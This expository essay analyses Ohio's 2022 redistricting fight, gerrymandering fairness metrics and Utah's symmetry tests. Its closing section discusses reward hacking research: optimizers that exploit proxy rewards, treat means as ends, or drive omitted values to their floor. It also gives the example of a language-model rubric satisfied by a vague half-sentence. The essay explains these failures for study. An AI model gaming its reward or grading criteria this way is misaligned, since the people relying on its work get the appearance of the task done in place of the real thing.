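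The dissenters' third argument was that close districts are good for voters. In a safe seat, the primary often decides who wins, and candidates appeal mainly to their own party's base. During the 2015 campaign, the chairman of the Ohio Democratic Party had called more competitive races the amendment's most important change. The majority agreed that the constitution allows competitive districts but objected to a plan that counted all of them toward one party's total. If the plan was meant to create competition, it created none in the 57 districts that Republicans expected to win.

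The two sides also disagreed about how competitive the 12 districts were. Kosuke Imai, an expert for the challengers, had checked who would have carried each district in nine past statewide elections. The dissenters noted that Democrats would have won the closest district in five of the nine elections and each of the next four districts in at least six. They assumed that the other seven were safer still, in which case Republicans would have won about four of the 12 on average. The majority, citing the same expert, put the average at six. The figures are hard to reconcile, but even four would have brought Republicans to 61 seats, almost as many as in the first plan.

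### A plan that matched 54 to 45

In its February ruling, the court changed how the commission had to count nearly even districts. The commission had to either leave them out of the calculation or credit them to the parties in close proportion to each party's statewide vote. The court did not define "nearly even" because it considered anything between 50% and 51% competitive by any reasonable measure.

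The commission adopted its next plan on 24 February by four to three, with one Republican joining the Democrats against it. On paper the plan was as proportional as it could be, with 54 Republican and 45 Democratic districts in the House, and 18 Republican and 15 Democratic districts in the Senate. House Speaker Bob Cupp, a Republican, pointed out that only five House districts fell in the range the court had criticised, down from 12. A plan proposed by the Democratic commissioners also had five.

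The districts just above that range tell a different story:

| House plan | Republican and Democratic districts | 50–51% Democratic | 51–52% Democratic | 50–52% Republican |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2022 | 57 and 42 | 12 | 2 | 0 |
| February 2022 | 54 and 45 | 5 | 14 | 0 |

The number of districts between 51% and 52% rose from two to 14. Some increase was likely, because the drafters needed three more Democratic districts and had few places to put them. But geography alone does not obviously explain why so many landed just above the range the court had called competitive.

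The Supreme Court of Ohio rejected this plan on 16 March in another 4–3 ruling. Across both chambers, 26 of the 60 Democratic districts were below 52%. The weakest Republican district was at 52.7%, and only two Republican House districts were below 55%. According to Michael Latner, another of the challengers' experts, a two-point swing towards Republicans would give them 74% of the House, and a two-point swing towards Democrats would gain them no seats. A third expert, Jonathan Rodden, calculated that Democrats would need an eight-point swing, to about 54% of the statewide vote, to win a one-seat House majority.

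The court's new counting method then excluded all 26 districts. Republicans led in 72 of the remaining 106, or 67.9%. By this measure, the plan that matched voters' preferences almost perfectly was less proportional than the 64.4% plan the court had rejected in January.

The dissenters accused the court of changing the standard after the fact, and they had a point. The constitution sets no cutoff. The February ruling had noted how many Democratic districts fell between 50% and 52%, but it had called only those below 51% competitive, so the commission learned that the cutoff was 52% only after it had drawn the plan. Fischer calculated that leaving out only the districts below 51% would put the Republican share at 57.6%, which he considered close enough. Moving the cutoff to 52% raised that share by ten points. A measure this sensitive to its cutoff gives a judge a lot of discretion, though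 in this case it was so sensitive because the drafters had put 19 districts between 51% and 52%.

Fischer also compared the plan with two rivals, one by Rodden and one by the Democratic commissioners. None of the three was balanced:

| Plan, House and Senate together | 50–53% Democratic | 50–53% Republican |
|---|---|---|
| Commission, February 2022 | 29 | 1 |
| Rodden | 14 | 4 |
| Democratic commissioners | 14 | 2 |

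If plans drawn by the commission's opponents lean the same way, geography probably explains part of the imbalance. But the commission's plan had twice as many narrowly Democratic districts as either rival plan, and Fischer acknowledged that it might have done better on this measure.

### What a mapmaker does at 52%

A mapmaker who wants to keep the advantage and satisfy the new rule can move a district from 51.9% Democratic to 52.1%. The district then counts in full, but it is only slightly easier for Democrats to hold in a bad year.

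The commission's next plan did this on a small scale. The commission had hired two outside mapmakers, whose combined House draft had three districts between 50% and 52% for each party. But at the 28 March deadline, the commission dropped their draft and adopted an edited version of the February plan. The edits left 92 of the 99 House districts unchanged and moved about a quarter of one percent of the population. Rodden found that they shifted a few Democratic districts from just under 52% to just over. The number of close districts in the two chambers fell from 26 to 23, and all 23 still leaned Democratic. The Supreme Court of Ohio rejected the plan on 14 April.

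The outside draft suggests that a balanced House plan was possible, although one of its drafters had not had time to check it against every rule. He also thought that adding narrowly Republican districts would make the plan less compact. His colleague disagreed, and the challengers submitted evidence that the outside plan scored better than the adopted one on three measures of shape.

The Republican leaders replied that the two plans would perform similarly in a five-point swing. The court dismissed this as irrelevant to whether the adopted plan was lawful. The comparison deserved a fuller answer, because balancing the districts within two points of even may not help much when the vote swings by five.

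Leaving close districts out of the count also gives mapmakers a new way to pass the test while favoring one party. Suppose a House plan has 43 safe Republican districts, 37 safe Democratic districts and 19 that are 51.9% Republican. Without those 19, Republicans have 43 of 80 districts, or 53.75%, which is almost exactly their share of the vote. In a typical year, however, they would win 62 seats, the same number as under the plan that started the dispute. The rule would allow such a plan, though Ohio's geography might not. The court's other option, crediting close districts to each party in proportion to its votes, has the same weakness if the districts would not actually split that way. Preventing this requires a reasonable number of close districts leaning toward each party, which is why the court also looked at whether they were balanced.

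Even with both requirements, a mapmaker could put many Democratic districts at 52.1% and keep nearly all the Republican ones above 55%. Raising the cutoff from 50% to 52% still helps, because it then takes a swing of more than two points, rather than a tiny one, to reverse the result in a district that barely passes. But each increase makes the target harder to meet where Democrats live close together, and it leaves fewer competitive seats.

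### The 2022 election

The commission readopted the February plan in May, and the Supreme Court of Ohio rejected it again. The court could not make the commission produce a lawful plan in time for the election. In *Gonidakis v. LaRose* (2022), a divided panel of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Ohio ordered the state to use the February plan for that year only, calling it "the best of our bad options".

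The plan had 54 Republican House districts on paper, but Republicans won 67 seats in the final count after a recount, according to the Associated Press' *Democratic incumbent holds seat after Ohio House recount* (2022). They had held 64 before the election. All 16 toss-up districts, which WYSU defined as those within a three-point margin, had counted as Democratic, but Republicans won 12 of them in the early results in its *Ohio Republicans build on supermajority with unconstitutional state legislative district maps*. Republicans also finished with 26 of the 33 Senate seats, according to the Ohio Academy of Family Physicians' *Election Results Legislative Update*, compared with 18 Republican districts on paper. Only 17 Senate seats were up for election, so the Senate total is weaker evidence about the plan.

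Cupp said the results showed that voters preferred his party's candidates, and that blaming the lines was a red herring. He may have been partly right. In the early results, Republicans also won a district that was not a toss-up, where Democrats had an expected advantage of more than 11 points. One election is not enough to separate the appeal of the candidates from the effect of the map. Still, the map determined how many seats Republicans would gain in a good year, and Latner calculated that a two-point swing toward Democrats would have gained them none.

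### Criteria shaped like a step

A pass-or-fail criterion gives no credit for falling short of its threshold, full credit for reaching it, and nothing extra for exceeding it. Someone who has to meet the criterion but wants something else will therefore do just enough to pass and use any remaining freedom to pursue the other goal. Cases often cluster barely inside the threshold as a result. In Ohio, districts clustered just above 50% in January and mostly between 51% and 52% in February, and a few moved past 52% in March.

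Some thresholds are so strict that landing just inside them hardly matters. If every district must be within one person of the target population, a mapmaker gains almost nothing by choosing where in that range to land. Landing just inside becomes a problem when the margin matters to the intended objective and the person being tested can choose it. A rubric item for a language model can have the same flaw. If it gives full credit for mentioning a drug's side effects, a vague half-sentence may earn as much as a useful explanation.

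A graded measure removes most of the reward for barely crossing. Imai proposed one for Ohio that divides each seat according to how often each party would have carried it in the nine past elections. One district that the commission called Democratic would have gone to Republicans four times, so it counted as four-ninths of a Republican seat. Added up this way, the January plan had 61.6 Republican House seats and not 57. (It was also more Republican than all 5,000 of the plans he had generated by computer for comparison.)

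Imai's measure still has small steps, one for each election, and a mapmaker who knew which elections it used could aim for narrow wins in those. Averaging the number of seats over a range of possible swings would smooth the steps further, but someone would have to choose the range. The court said Imai's method was more accurate than the commission's but declined to require it, and kept a cutoff. A cutoff is easier to write into law and to check, but it has to be announced in advance to give mapmakers fair notice, and they then know exactly how far they can go and still pass.

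## What happens when several fairness metrics are applied to one map

Ohio's test used only the number of districts on each side of 50%. Political scientists and mathematicians have proposed metrics that use each party's share of the vote in every district, so that a narrow win counts differently from a landslide. None of these metrics is reliable alone, and requiring a map to pass several helps only if the added metrics rule out gerrymanders that pass the first.

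### Four fairness metrics

Let Vᵢ be party A's share of the vote in district i. The simplest of the four metrics is

mean-median difference = median of the Vᵢ − mean of the Vᵢ

The mean-median difference is party A's vote share in the median district minus its average share across all districts. Its proponents read a positive value as an advantage for A. If a mapmaker packs party B's voters into a few districts, A does very badly there, which lowers its average share but not its share in the median district. If turnout is equal across districts and every district swings by the same amount, the difference is how far A can fall below half the votes and still win half the seats.

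The efficiency gap, which Nicholas Stephanopoulos and Eric McGhee proposed in 2015, counts wasted votes. A party wastes all its votes in a district it loses, and every vote above half in a district it wins.

efficiency gap = (B's wasted votes − A's wasted votes) / all votes

Again, a positive value points to an advantage for A. In a district that A wins with share v, B wastes 1 − v of the votes and A wastes v − ½, a difference of 3/2 − 2v. In a district that A loses, the difference is ½ − 2v. With equal turnout, averaging over all districts gives

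efficiency gap = (S − ½) − 2(V − ½)

where S is A's share of the seats and V its share of the votes. The gap is therefore zero when a party's lead in seats is twice its lead in votes, so that 55% of the votes bring 60% of the seats.

*Declination as a Metric to Detect Partisan Gerrymandering* (2018) shows that the efficiency gap is also unstable when districts are close. If party A has 51% of the vote in every district, it wins every seat and the gap is 0.48. If A drops to 49% in every district, it loses every seat and the gap becomes −0.48. In 2018, Missouri voters approved a reform that asked for both a small efficiency gap and competitive districts. According to *Don't Trust a Single Gerrymandering Metric* (Ratliff, Somersille and Veomett, 2024), the reform's drafters did not understand that the two could not be achieved together.

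Declination is meant to detect packing and cracking from the pattern of district results. To calculate it, analysts order the districts from a party's worst to its best and plot the party's vote share in each. They then draw one line from the centre of the losing districts to the point where the sequence crosses 50%, and another from there to the centre of the winning districts. If a party loses many districts narrowly and wins a few by a lot, the slope changes sharply at the crossing. Declination is the difference between the two lines' angles, scaled to run from −1 to 1. It is undefined when one party wins every district.

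The Geography and Election Outcome (GEO) metric also uses the map itself. For each district a party lost, a program tries to raise the party's vote share to 50% by swapping vote shares with neighbouring districts. It cannot lower the party's share below 55% in a safe seat, or far below the neighbourhood average in any district. The party's GEO score is the number of lost districts that become even contests, so a high score suggests different lines could have served the party better.

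*The Geography and Election Outcome (GEO) Metric* (Campisi, Somersille and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of what the other metrics miss. In each of two ten-district states, a party has just over 60% in four districts, 46% in another four and 10% in the last two. The efficiency gap is zero in both states. In the first, the 46% districts border the party's strongholds, and the party's GEO score is 3. In the second, the two 10% districts lie between the strongholds and the 46% districts, and the GEO scores show no advantage for either party. The first map looks like cracking, while the second may only reflect where people live.

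### Two small states with the same vote

Suppose party A wins 52% of the vote in two states with five districts each and equal turnout.

| A's share in each district (%) | A's seats | Mean-median difference | Efficiency gap | Declination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30, 52, 52, 52, 74 | 4 of 5 | 0 | 0.26 | 0.59 |
| 58, 58, 58, 43, 43 | 3 of 5 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.05 |

In the first state the median and the mean are both 52, so the mean-median difference is zero even though A wins 80% of the seats. Out of 500 votes, A wastes 60 and B wastes 190, which gives an efficiency gap of 130/500, or 0.26. If four points of the vote moved to B in every district, B would have 52% and would win four of the five seats, so the map treats the parties alike, but it gives a large bonus to whichever party is slightly ahead. Both numbers are defensible because the mean-median difference reflects the equal treatment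 and the efficiency gap reflects the size of the bonus.

The second state looks much better. Its first two scores are both below 0.08, the point at which Stephanopoulos and McGhee treated an efficiency gap as suspect. If A then loses seven points in every district, it has 45% of the vote overall. Its district shares become 51, 51, 51, 36 and 36, and it still holds three of the five seats.

The efficiency gap is calculated from a single election, so it did not show this risk. After the swing it would be 0.20 with the same map. The mean-median difference did show the risk, because a value of 0.06 means that A can fall six points short of half the votes and still win half the seats. But 0.06 is within the limit of 0.08, so a mapmaker who cares more about a durable majority than about a fourth seat can pass both tests.

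### A search for extreme plans that pass

Ratliff and colleagues tested the four metrics on real precincts in six states with different political geographies (Massachusetts, Michigan, Oklahoma, Oregon, Pennsylvania and Texas). They tested 18 maps, three per state: one for Congress and one for each chamber of the state legislature. For each state, they used one past statewide election to represent voters' preferences on all three maps.

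The researchers searched for extreme plans using a method called short bursts. A program starts from one plan, makes ten random changes in a row, and keeps the resulting plan that wins the most districts for the chosen party. The next burst of ten starts from that plan. Each run had 5,000 steps, and they normally did ten runs for each party and map.

The first search had no limit on any metric. Each of the next four allowed only plans whose score on one metric stayed within a limit. The limits were ±0.08 for the efficiency gap and the mean-median difference, which run from −0.5 to 0.5, and ±0.16 for declination and the GEO ratio, which run from −1 to 1. (The GEO ratio is the difference between the parties' GEO scores divided by the number of districts.) The table gives the most seats the searches found for each party, with Democrats first.

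| Map and number of seats | No limit | Mean-median | Efficiency gap | Declination | GEO ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts Congress, 9 | 9 / 1 | 9 / 1 | – | – | 9 / 1 |
| Massachusetts House, 160 | 148 / 41 | 148 / 41 | 136 / 41 | 142 / 38 | 134 / 42 |
| Massachusetts Senate, 40 | 40 / 10 | 40 / 10 | 35 / 10 | 40 / 8 | 36 / 10 |
| Michigan Congress, 13 | 10 / 12 | 10 / 12 | 8 / 8 | 8 / 8 | 8 / 10 |
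| Michigan House, 110 | 59 / 78 | 59 / 78 | 60 / 65 | 60 / 62 | 60 / 69 |
| Michigan Senate, 38 | 24 / 29 | 24 / 29 | 22 / 22 | 22 / 22 | 21 / 25 |
| Oklahoma Congress, 5 | 2 / 5 | 2 / 5 | – | 1 / 4 | 1 / 5 |
| Oklahoma House, 101 | 41 / 83 | 41 / 83 | 40 / 71 | 40 / 73 | 39 / 76 |
| Oklahoma Senate, 48 | 21 / 43 | 21 / 43 | 21 / 35 | 20 / 37 | 20 / 39 |
| Oregon Congress, 5 | 4 / 4 | 4 / 4 | 3 / 2 | 3 / 2 | 4 / 3 |
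| Oregon House, 60 | 40 / 39 | 40 / 39 | 38 / 33 | 37 / 32 | 36 / 36 |
| Oregon Senate, 30 | 22 / 22 | 22 / 22 | 19 / 16 | 19 / 16 | 19 / 18 |
| Pennsylvania Congress, 18 | 11 / 15 | 10 / 15 | 9 / 11 | 10 / 11 | 9 / 12 |
| Pennsylvania House, 203 | 98 / 145 | 98 / 145 | 98 / 123 | 98 / 120 | 98 / 130 |
| Pennsylvania Senate, 50 | 27 / 41 | 27 / 41 | 27 / 31 | 27 / 30 | 27 / 33 |
| Texas Congress, 36 | 16 / 34 | 16 / 34 | 13 / 30 | 13 / 31 | 13 / 31 |
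| Texas House, 150 | 58 / 124 | 58 / 124 | 57 / 123 | 58 / 109 | 59 / 113 |
| Texas Senate, 31 | 14 / 29 | 14 / 29 | 12 / 26 | 11 / 27 | 11 / 27 |

The dashes mark searches that could not start, either because no plan in a trial run was within the limit or because one party won every seat, which left declination undefined. In a few cases, a search with a limit found one more seat than the search without a limit, so the figures are near the true maximum but not always at it.

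The mean-median limit had almost no effect on how many seats a party could win. It lowered the maximum in only one of 36 cases, by one seat, where each case is one party's search on one map. In an election that split Michigan's voters almost evenly, Republicans could still win 12 of the state's 13 congressional districts without leaving the permitted range.

The other three metrics did limit how many seats a mapmaker could win for a party. The efficiency gap lowered the maximum in 26 of 32 cases, declination in 29 of 34 and the GEO ratio in 26 of 36. In Michigan, the most Republican congressional plan fell from 12 seats to eight under the efficiency gap. Ratliff and colleagues conclude that every metric can be gamed. This is true in the sense they define, because each metric has at least one map where a party can still win as many seats as it could without the metric. But their table is also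 decent evidence that three of the four metrics usually reduce the number of seats a gerrymanderer can win.

The study did not search for the most extreme plans that satisfy all four limits together. Still, a plan within all four limits must be within each one, so the smallest number for a party in a given row of the table is roughly the most that party could win. For Republicans in Michigan's congressional map, that number is eight, and either the efficiency gap or declination alone holds them to it. In the Texas House, the efficiency gap leaves Republicans 123 of their 124 seats, while declination cuts them to 109, so a state that used only the efficiency gap would gain a lot from adding declination.

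### Ninety-eight seats in Pennsylvania

Ratliff and colleagues looked through the unlimited runs by hand for both chambers of Pennsylvania's legislature. They found plans that won Democrats the maximum of 98 House seats or 27 Senate seats and were within all four limits. They take this as a sign that using more metrics does not solve the problem.

The vote data come from the 2016 US Senate race, in which the Democrat won 49.3% of the two-party vote. Ninety-eight of 203 seats is 48.3%, slightly less than a proportional share. If turnout were equal across districts, the efficiency gap would be about −0.003 from the Democrats' side, and they would need 115 seats to exceed the limit. No search found a plan with close to that many. The state Senate plan gives Democrats 54% of the seats, and its efficiency gap of about 0.05 is still well within the limit.

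So the efficiency gap worked as intended on these plans. They are extreme only compared with what Pennsylvania's geography normally produces. Democrats there live close together, so a mapmaker has to work hard to get them to 98 seats. Whether that makes the plan a gerrymander depends on the objective. A plan at the edge of what is possible is suspicious to someone who wants no party to gain from the choice of lines, but it is one of the best available for someone who wants seats to follow votes.

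The Republican results are stronger evidence against the metrics. With 50.7% of the vote, Republicans could win 145 House seats, or 71%, and stay within the mean-median limit. Even declination, the strictest of the four on this map, allowed them 120 seats, or 59%.

The search also had more freedom than a real mapmaker has. Congressional districts could differ from the target population by up to 5%, and state legislative districts by up to 12%, because the program tended to get stuck under tighter rules. Real congressional districts must have almost exactly equal populations. The program also had no rule against splitting counties or towns, and no compactness rule beyond its built-in tendency to draw compact districts. Real limits would probably lower many of the numbers in the table, including those in the first column.

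### Why tighter limits are hard to set

If ±0.08 is too loose, a state could choose a smaller limit. Ratliff and colleagues accept that this would work to some extent for every metric except the mean-median difference, because plans with more extreme seat counts tend to have more extreme scores on those metrics. In their search for Democratic seats in Texas, plans with a mean-median difference of about −0.003 gave Democrats from 8 to 16 of the 36 seats, so no limit on that score can separate those plans.

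For the other metrics, zero is not a neutral value. Ratliff and colleagues generated 20,000 plans for each map without regard to party. Texas's congressional plans had efficiency gaps from about −0.10 to 0.075, but none of Pennsylvania's state House or congressional plans had a gap that favoured Democrats. A narrow band around zero would be easy to meet in one state and would exclude most neutral plans in another. It would also treat the parties differently within a state. In the table, the limits usually take more seats from Republicans than from Democrats.

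A state could shift the band to suit its geography, but it would then have to set different limits for the two parties, which voters and courts may well see as unfair. It would also need a large set of neutral plans to find out where the band belongs. When maps were compared with such a set, the efficiency gap, declination and GEO scores identified the same unusual maps as a simple seat count. The mean-median difference did worse, missing Pennsylvania's 2011 congressional map and flagging three maps that nobody had called gerrymanders.

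Ratliff and colleagues recommend the GEO metric, which all three of them helped create, for cases where nobody can generate neutral plans. In their own table, GEO restrained Republicans less than declination did on nearly every map, but it has the advantage of identifying particular districts that look suspicious.

### Metrics that disagree about who benefits

A rule with several metrics must also account for disagreements between them. *'Partisan Bias' is Like 'Cancer'* (Ramsay, 2025) compared eight metrics on 4.62 million computer-generated plans from seven states and counted how often each pair disagreed about which party a plan favoured. The table covers five of the eight. Proportionality compares a party's share of seats with its share of votes, and partisan bias is how far a party's share of seats would exceed half if the vote were tied.

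| | Efficiency gap | Mean-median | Declination | Partisan bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportionality | 15% | 34% | 28% | 33% |
| Efficiency gap | | 20% | 14% | 19% |
| Mean-median | | | 5% | 5% |
| Declination | | | | 4% |

The mean-median difference, declination and partisan bias agree with each other on which party a map favors roughly 95% of the time. They disagree more with the two metrics based on seat totals. A court that already uses two of the first three may therefore learn little about who benefits by adding the third. The addition can still matter when the metrics are used as limits, since a limit on declination restrained mapmakers far more than one on the mean-median difference did.

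Fairness metrics contradict each other most often where one party dominates. New York votes about 65% Democratic, and in one plan Democrats would win about five more of the 26 congressional seats than their proportional share. Yet the mean-median difference, declination and a third measure of packing all indicated a Republican advantage. The state has so many Democrats that any plan packs a lot of them into lopsided districts, where their votes count for less even though their party wins more than its share. Ramsay argues that both descriptions are right and that people should say which kind of bias they mean. In a dispute, however, each side can pick the description that helps it, as the parties in Pennsylvania did with shape scores.

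### What symmetry scores can and cannot detect

The mean-median difference and partisan bias are both symmetry metrics. They are based on the principle that if one party gets a certain share of seats with 55% of the vote, the other party should get the same share when it has 55%. This principle is appealing and has a long history in political science, but it does not limit how many seats the leading party wins.

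Party A has 60% of the vote in each of three hypothetical five-district plans. In the first, it has 60% in every district and wins all five. In the second, its shares are 45%, 60%, 60%, 60% and 75%, and it wins four. In the third, its shares are 45%, 45%, 60%, 75% and 75%, and it wins three. In each plan, the median equals the mean and as many districts are above the mean as below it, so both metrics are zero.

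DeFord and Veomett (2025), in *Bounds and Bugs*, prove a general version. If turnout is equal and a party has at least 50% but less than 75% of the votes, some set of district results gives it any share of seats from half to all of them with both metrics at zero. They also work out the full range of possible scores. For a party with vote share V between 50% and 75% and a seat share S above half, the mean-median difference can take any value with

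½ − V < mean-median difference < the smaller of 1 − V and V − S + ½

If a party wins 60% of the votes, the lowest possible score is −0.10 no matter how many seats it wins. The highest possible score is 0.40 if it wins 60% of the seats but only 0.10 if it wins all of them, so the range of scores that would indicate an advantage shrinks as the advantage grows.

Partisan bias can also change sign when vote shares in most districts barely change. In one of DeFord and Veomett's examples, a party has 37% of the vote in one district, 61% in eight and 75% in the last. In another, it has 49% in one district, 59% in eight and 79% in the last. Both times it wins nine of the ten seats with 60% of the total vote. But partisan bias is +0.4 in the first election, indicating a severe gerrymander in the party's favour, and −0.4 in the second, indicating an equally severe one against it. The sign depends on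 whether the eight middle districts lie just above or just below the party's average.

These results come from elections constructed to fit the theorem, and they might not be possible with real voters. DeFord and Veomett therefore ran short bursts on the same 18 maps that Ratliff and colleagues used. On every map, the two symmetry metrics had similar ranges whether a party was winning a moderate number of seats or close to the maximum. DeFord and Veomett use the number of seats won as their standard throughout, but they acknowledge that a mapmaker may want a secure majority instead. The mean-median difference does measure something useful in the second small state above.

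### Utah's pass-or-fail symmetry tests

These mathematical problems became a legal problem in Utah. In 2018, the state's voters passed Proposition 4, which banned maps that "purposefully or unduly" favour a party and called for maps to be checked with the best available methods, "including measures of partisan symmetry". Utah has four congressional seats and votes heavily Republican.

In *Implementing partisan symmetry*, DeFord, Dhamankar and colleagues (2020) had warned what would happen there. They generated 100,000 plans and applied the votes from the 2016 US Senate race, in which Republicans had about 71.5% of the vote. Democrats won a seat in 5,734 of the plans, and the symmetry scores marked every one of those as a large Republican gerrymander. Every plan with good scores gave Republicans all four seats.

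If the Republican vote shares in four districts are 48, 76, 80 and 82 percent, Democrats win one district. The mean is 71.5 and the median is 78, for a mean-median difference of +0.065 in favour of Republicans. If Democratic voters are spread more evenly, so that the shares are 66, 71, 72 and 77 percent, the mean and median are both 71.5 and the difference is zero, but Democrats win nothing. Partisan bias also favours Republicans under the first plan and is zero under the second, because in a hypothetical tied election Republicans would win three of the four seats under the first plan and two under the second.

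In October 2025 Utah's Republican legislature made these two metrics mandatory for congressional maps. A plan failed if its partisan bias was not exactly zero or if its mean-median difference was above 2%. The law also required a comparison with computer-generated plans, but in some circumstances mapmakers first had to discard every plan that failed the partisan bias test, so that test's defect could also affect the comparison. The legislature did not apply the partisan bias test to its own districts, which would have failed it.

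The legislature's side could rely on the text of Proposition 4, which names partisan symmetry, and one of its experts, Jonathan Katz, considers partisan bias the only valid measure of that symmetry. But Katz had not studied how the test would work in Utah, and he agreed in court that nobody should apply such measures as knife-edge thresholds. He had also written that Utah's Republican lawmakers would prefer this metric. The Third Judicial District Court's *Ruling and Order* (10 November 2025) blocked the law. The judge found that nearly all plans with four Republican seats passed the partisan bias test and most plans with one Democratic seat failed it. Of the 10,000 plans that Jowei Chen had generated under Proposition 4's neutral rules, only six met the mean-median limit.

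The court also rejected the legislature's new map, in which every district was at least 56% Republican, and adopted one the plaintiffs had submitted. How unusual a Republican sweep is in Utah depends on the rules for drawing comparison plans. A sweep was the normal result in DeFord and colleagues' sample, which had no rule about keeping cities and counties whole. The court, however, found the legislature's map more Republican than over 99% of the plans to be expected under Proposition 4.

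Ohio's drafters had adjusted a map to fit a test that voters had approved, whereas Utah's legislators wrote the test themselves and chose metrics on which their preferred map would do well. Using two metrics did not prevent this, because both fail in the same way when one party is far ahead. Michael Barber, an expert for the legislature, had instead recommended in his report that several suitable metrics be read together and compared with neutral plans.

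Bernard Grofman and Gary King limited their symmetry proposal to potentially competitive places, which they suggested might be those where each party gets 40% to 60% of the vote. That limit fairly answers the objection about states like Utah, but the other problems remain. In North Carolina, where Republicans had 53% of the 2016 Senate vote, DeFord and colleagues found many plans that gave Republicans 11 of 13 seats and had nearly perfect mean-median scores.

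### Combining symmetry with compactness

A state could also pair a symmetry score with a compactness rule, since symmetry depends on votes and compactness depends on geography. Schutzman (2020), in *Trade-Offs in Fair Redistricting*, measured how much the two conflict in North Carolina and Pennsylvania. A program started from random congressional plans and made small changes that improved compactness, symmetry or both. Schutzman then kept the plans that no other plan beat on both measures.

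He measured compactness by the average Polsby-Popper score, and symmetry by comparing the seats each party would win at every possible share of the vote, on a scale where 1 means identical treatment. This symmetry test is stricter than the mean-median difference, which uses only one point on the curve of seats against votes.

In North Carolina, the most compact plans already scored about 0.99 on symmetry, so a mapmaker could have both with almost no trade-off. In Pennsylvania, the most compact plans scored about 0.92. The 2011 Pennsylvania map that the state's supreme court struck down scored about 0.9, so a symmetry threshold would barely distinguish a notorious gerrymander from a plan drawn for compactness. Nearly perfect symmetry was also possible in Pennsylvania, but only with districts that extended thin strips into Philadelphia and split the Pittsburgh area into four parts.

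Schutzman's explanation is that Pennsylvania's Democrats are concentrated in distant corners of the state, while several of North Carolina's Democratic cities lie near the middle, where compact districts can combine them with rural areas. In both states, the trade-off was steeper near perfect symmetry, where giving up a little symmetry allowed much more compact districts. A rule demanding the best possible symmetry score would therefore make districts much less compact, and a slightly lower threshold would be easier to meet.

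It would also be easier to meet in bad faith. The program that drew the North Carolina plans with 11 Republican seats produces reasonably compact districts, so those plans could combine acceptable shapes with an excellent mean-median score. Schutzman's fuller symmetry measure might catch some of them, but the first small state above is also perfectly symmetric by that measure, even though A wins four of its five seats with 52% of the vote.

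## What theory says about objectives that leave something out

A partisan mapmaker seeks seats within the limits set by the state's criteria, whereas a training algorithm optimizes a reward made up of the criteria. Adding a criterion changes these two optimization problems in different ways.

### A new threshold and a new reward

The mapmaker looks for the feasible plan that does most for a private aim, such as the number of seats. A training algorithm looks for the policy x that scores best on a weighted sum of proxies:

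maximize w₁p₁(x) + w₂p₂(x) + … + wₘpₘ(x)

Any new threshold, such as a compactness rule, can only remove plans from the mapmaker's choice, so it never helps the party win more seats. A new proxy leaves every policy available but changes how the algorithm ranks them, so one that scored badly before may now rank first. People may like that policy either more or less than the one that ranked first before.

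The guarantee about thresholds covers only the private aim. A threshold can still make the outcome worse for the public by ruling out good plans. In Pennsylvania, for example, a minimum compactness score of 0.30 would have ruled out a nearly proportional plan.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which adding a reward helps. A robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which its owner values equally. If the owner rewards only the attic, the robot earns more for cleaning the attic than for cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner would rather have two clean rooms than one. If the owner also rewards the bedroom, the robot can no longer earn more by cleaning a set of rooms the owner likes less, even though the kitchen still earns nothing.

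A longer list can also make things worse. Suppose the kitchen is worth 3 to the owner and the other two rooms are worth 1 and 1.5. Rewarding only the kitchen leaves out two rooms, but it never makes the robot prefer a worse result, because the kitchen is worth more than the other two together. If the owner rewards all three rooms equally, the robot earns 2 for cleaning the attic and bedroom and 1 for cleaning the kitchen. When it has to choose, it will clean the pair worth 2.5 and leave the kitchen, which is worth 3.

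An extra reward can do much more damage if it is given for a step on the way to the goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes an agent that starts in a waiting state with a reward of 0. Its attempts to leave rarely succeed, say 1% of the time. When one does, the agent enters an intermediate state with a reward of −1, from which it can move on to the goal, with a reward of 20, before returning to the start. A full cycle takes 102 steps on average and gives a total reward of 19, or about 0.19 per step.

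Suppose the designer tries to encourage progress by changing the intermediate reward from −1 to +1. The agent can earn 1 per step by staying in the intermediate state forever, but only about 0.21 per step by continuing to the goal. It therefore stays, and its true reward is −1 at every step, the worst possible result. Marklund and colleagues prove that even a slight confusion of means with ends has this effect in their example if the goal is valuable enough and the wait is long enough. They also argue that reward models learned from human choices are prone to this error, because people often choose a step for what it leads to.

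### A reward that names some of what matters

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) ask when leaving something out of a reward is harmful. In their model, people value L attributes of the state of the world, and their utility U is continuous and increases with each one. The reward is also continuous and increasing, but it depends on only J of the attributes, where J is less than L.

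Resources are limited, so a state s is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C is a continuous function that increases with every attribute. Once the resources are used up, increasing one attribute requires decreasing another. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The optimizer moves through possible states, increasing the reward as much as these constraints allow.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove in their first theorem that if this process settles at some state, every omitted attribute is at its floor. If an omitted attribute were above its floor, the optimizer could increase the reward by lowering that attribute slightly and using the freed resources to raise a rewarded one, so the process would not have settled. They point out that ending at the floor may not be a bad outcome, since the floor could be tolerable.

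The argument also applies to a mapmaker if we treat seats as the reward and the thresholds as minimums. A criterion that conflicts with winning seats should end up barely met, as happened with the 12 Ohio districts that were between 50% and 51% Democratic. The argument fits only loosely, because plans change in discrete steps and meeting some criteria barely hurts the party. For example, the Republican leaders' plan in Pennsylvania split fewer counties than the governor's did.

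### Four attributes and two rewards

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100, a limit that represents users' limited attention and screen space. The designers reward only revenue and engagement, because diversity is hard to measure and well-being is even harder.

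In this example, no attribute can fall below zero, and the system starts at (1, 1, 7, 7), with plenty of diversity and well-being. The table shows what happens as an optimizer raises the two rewarded attributes together.

| State | Reward | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 7, 7) | 2 | 16 |
| (5, 5, 5, 5) | 10 | 20 |
| (7, 7, 1, 1) | 14 | 16 |
| (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0) | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At the start, giving up a little diversity frees enough resources for about seven times as much revenue, so the designers gain from the trade. At (5, 5, 5, 5) the exchange is one for one. After that, each trade lowers utility, but the optimizer continues because the reward keeps rising. The last stage adds 0.14 to the reward and lowers utility by 1.86. A designer who checked the system at any point in the first half would have seen the reward and utility rise together.

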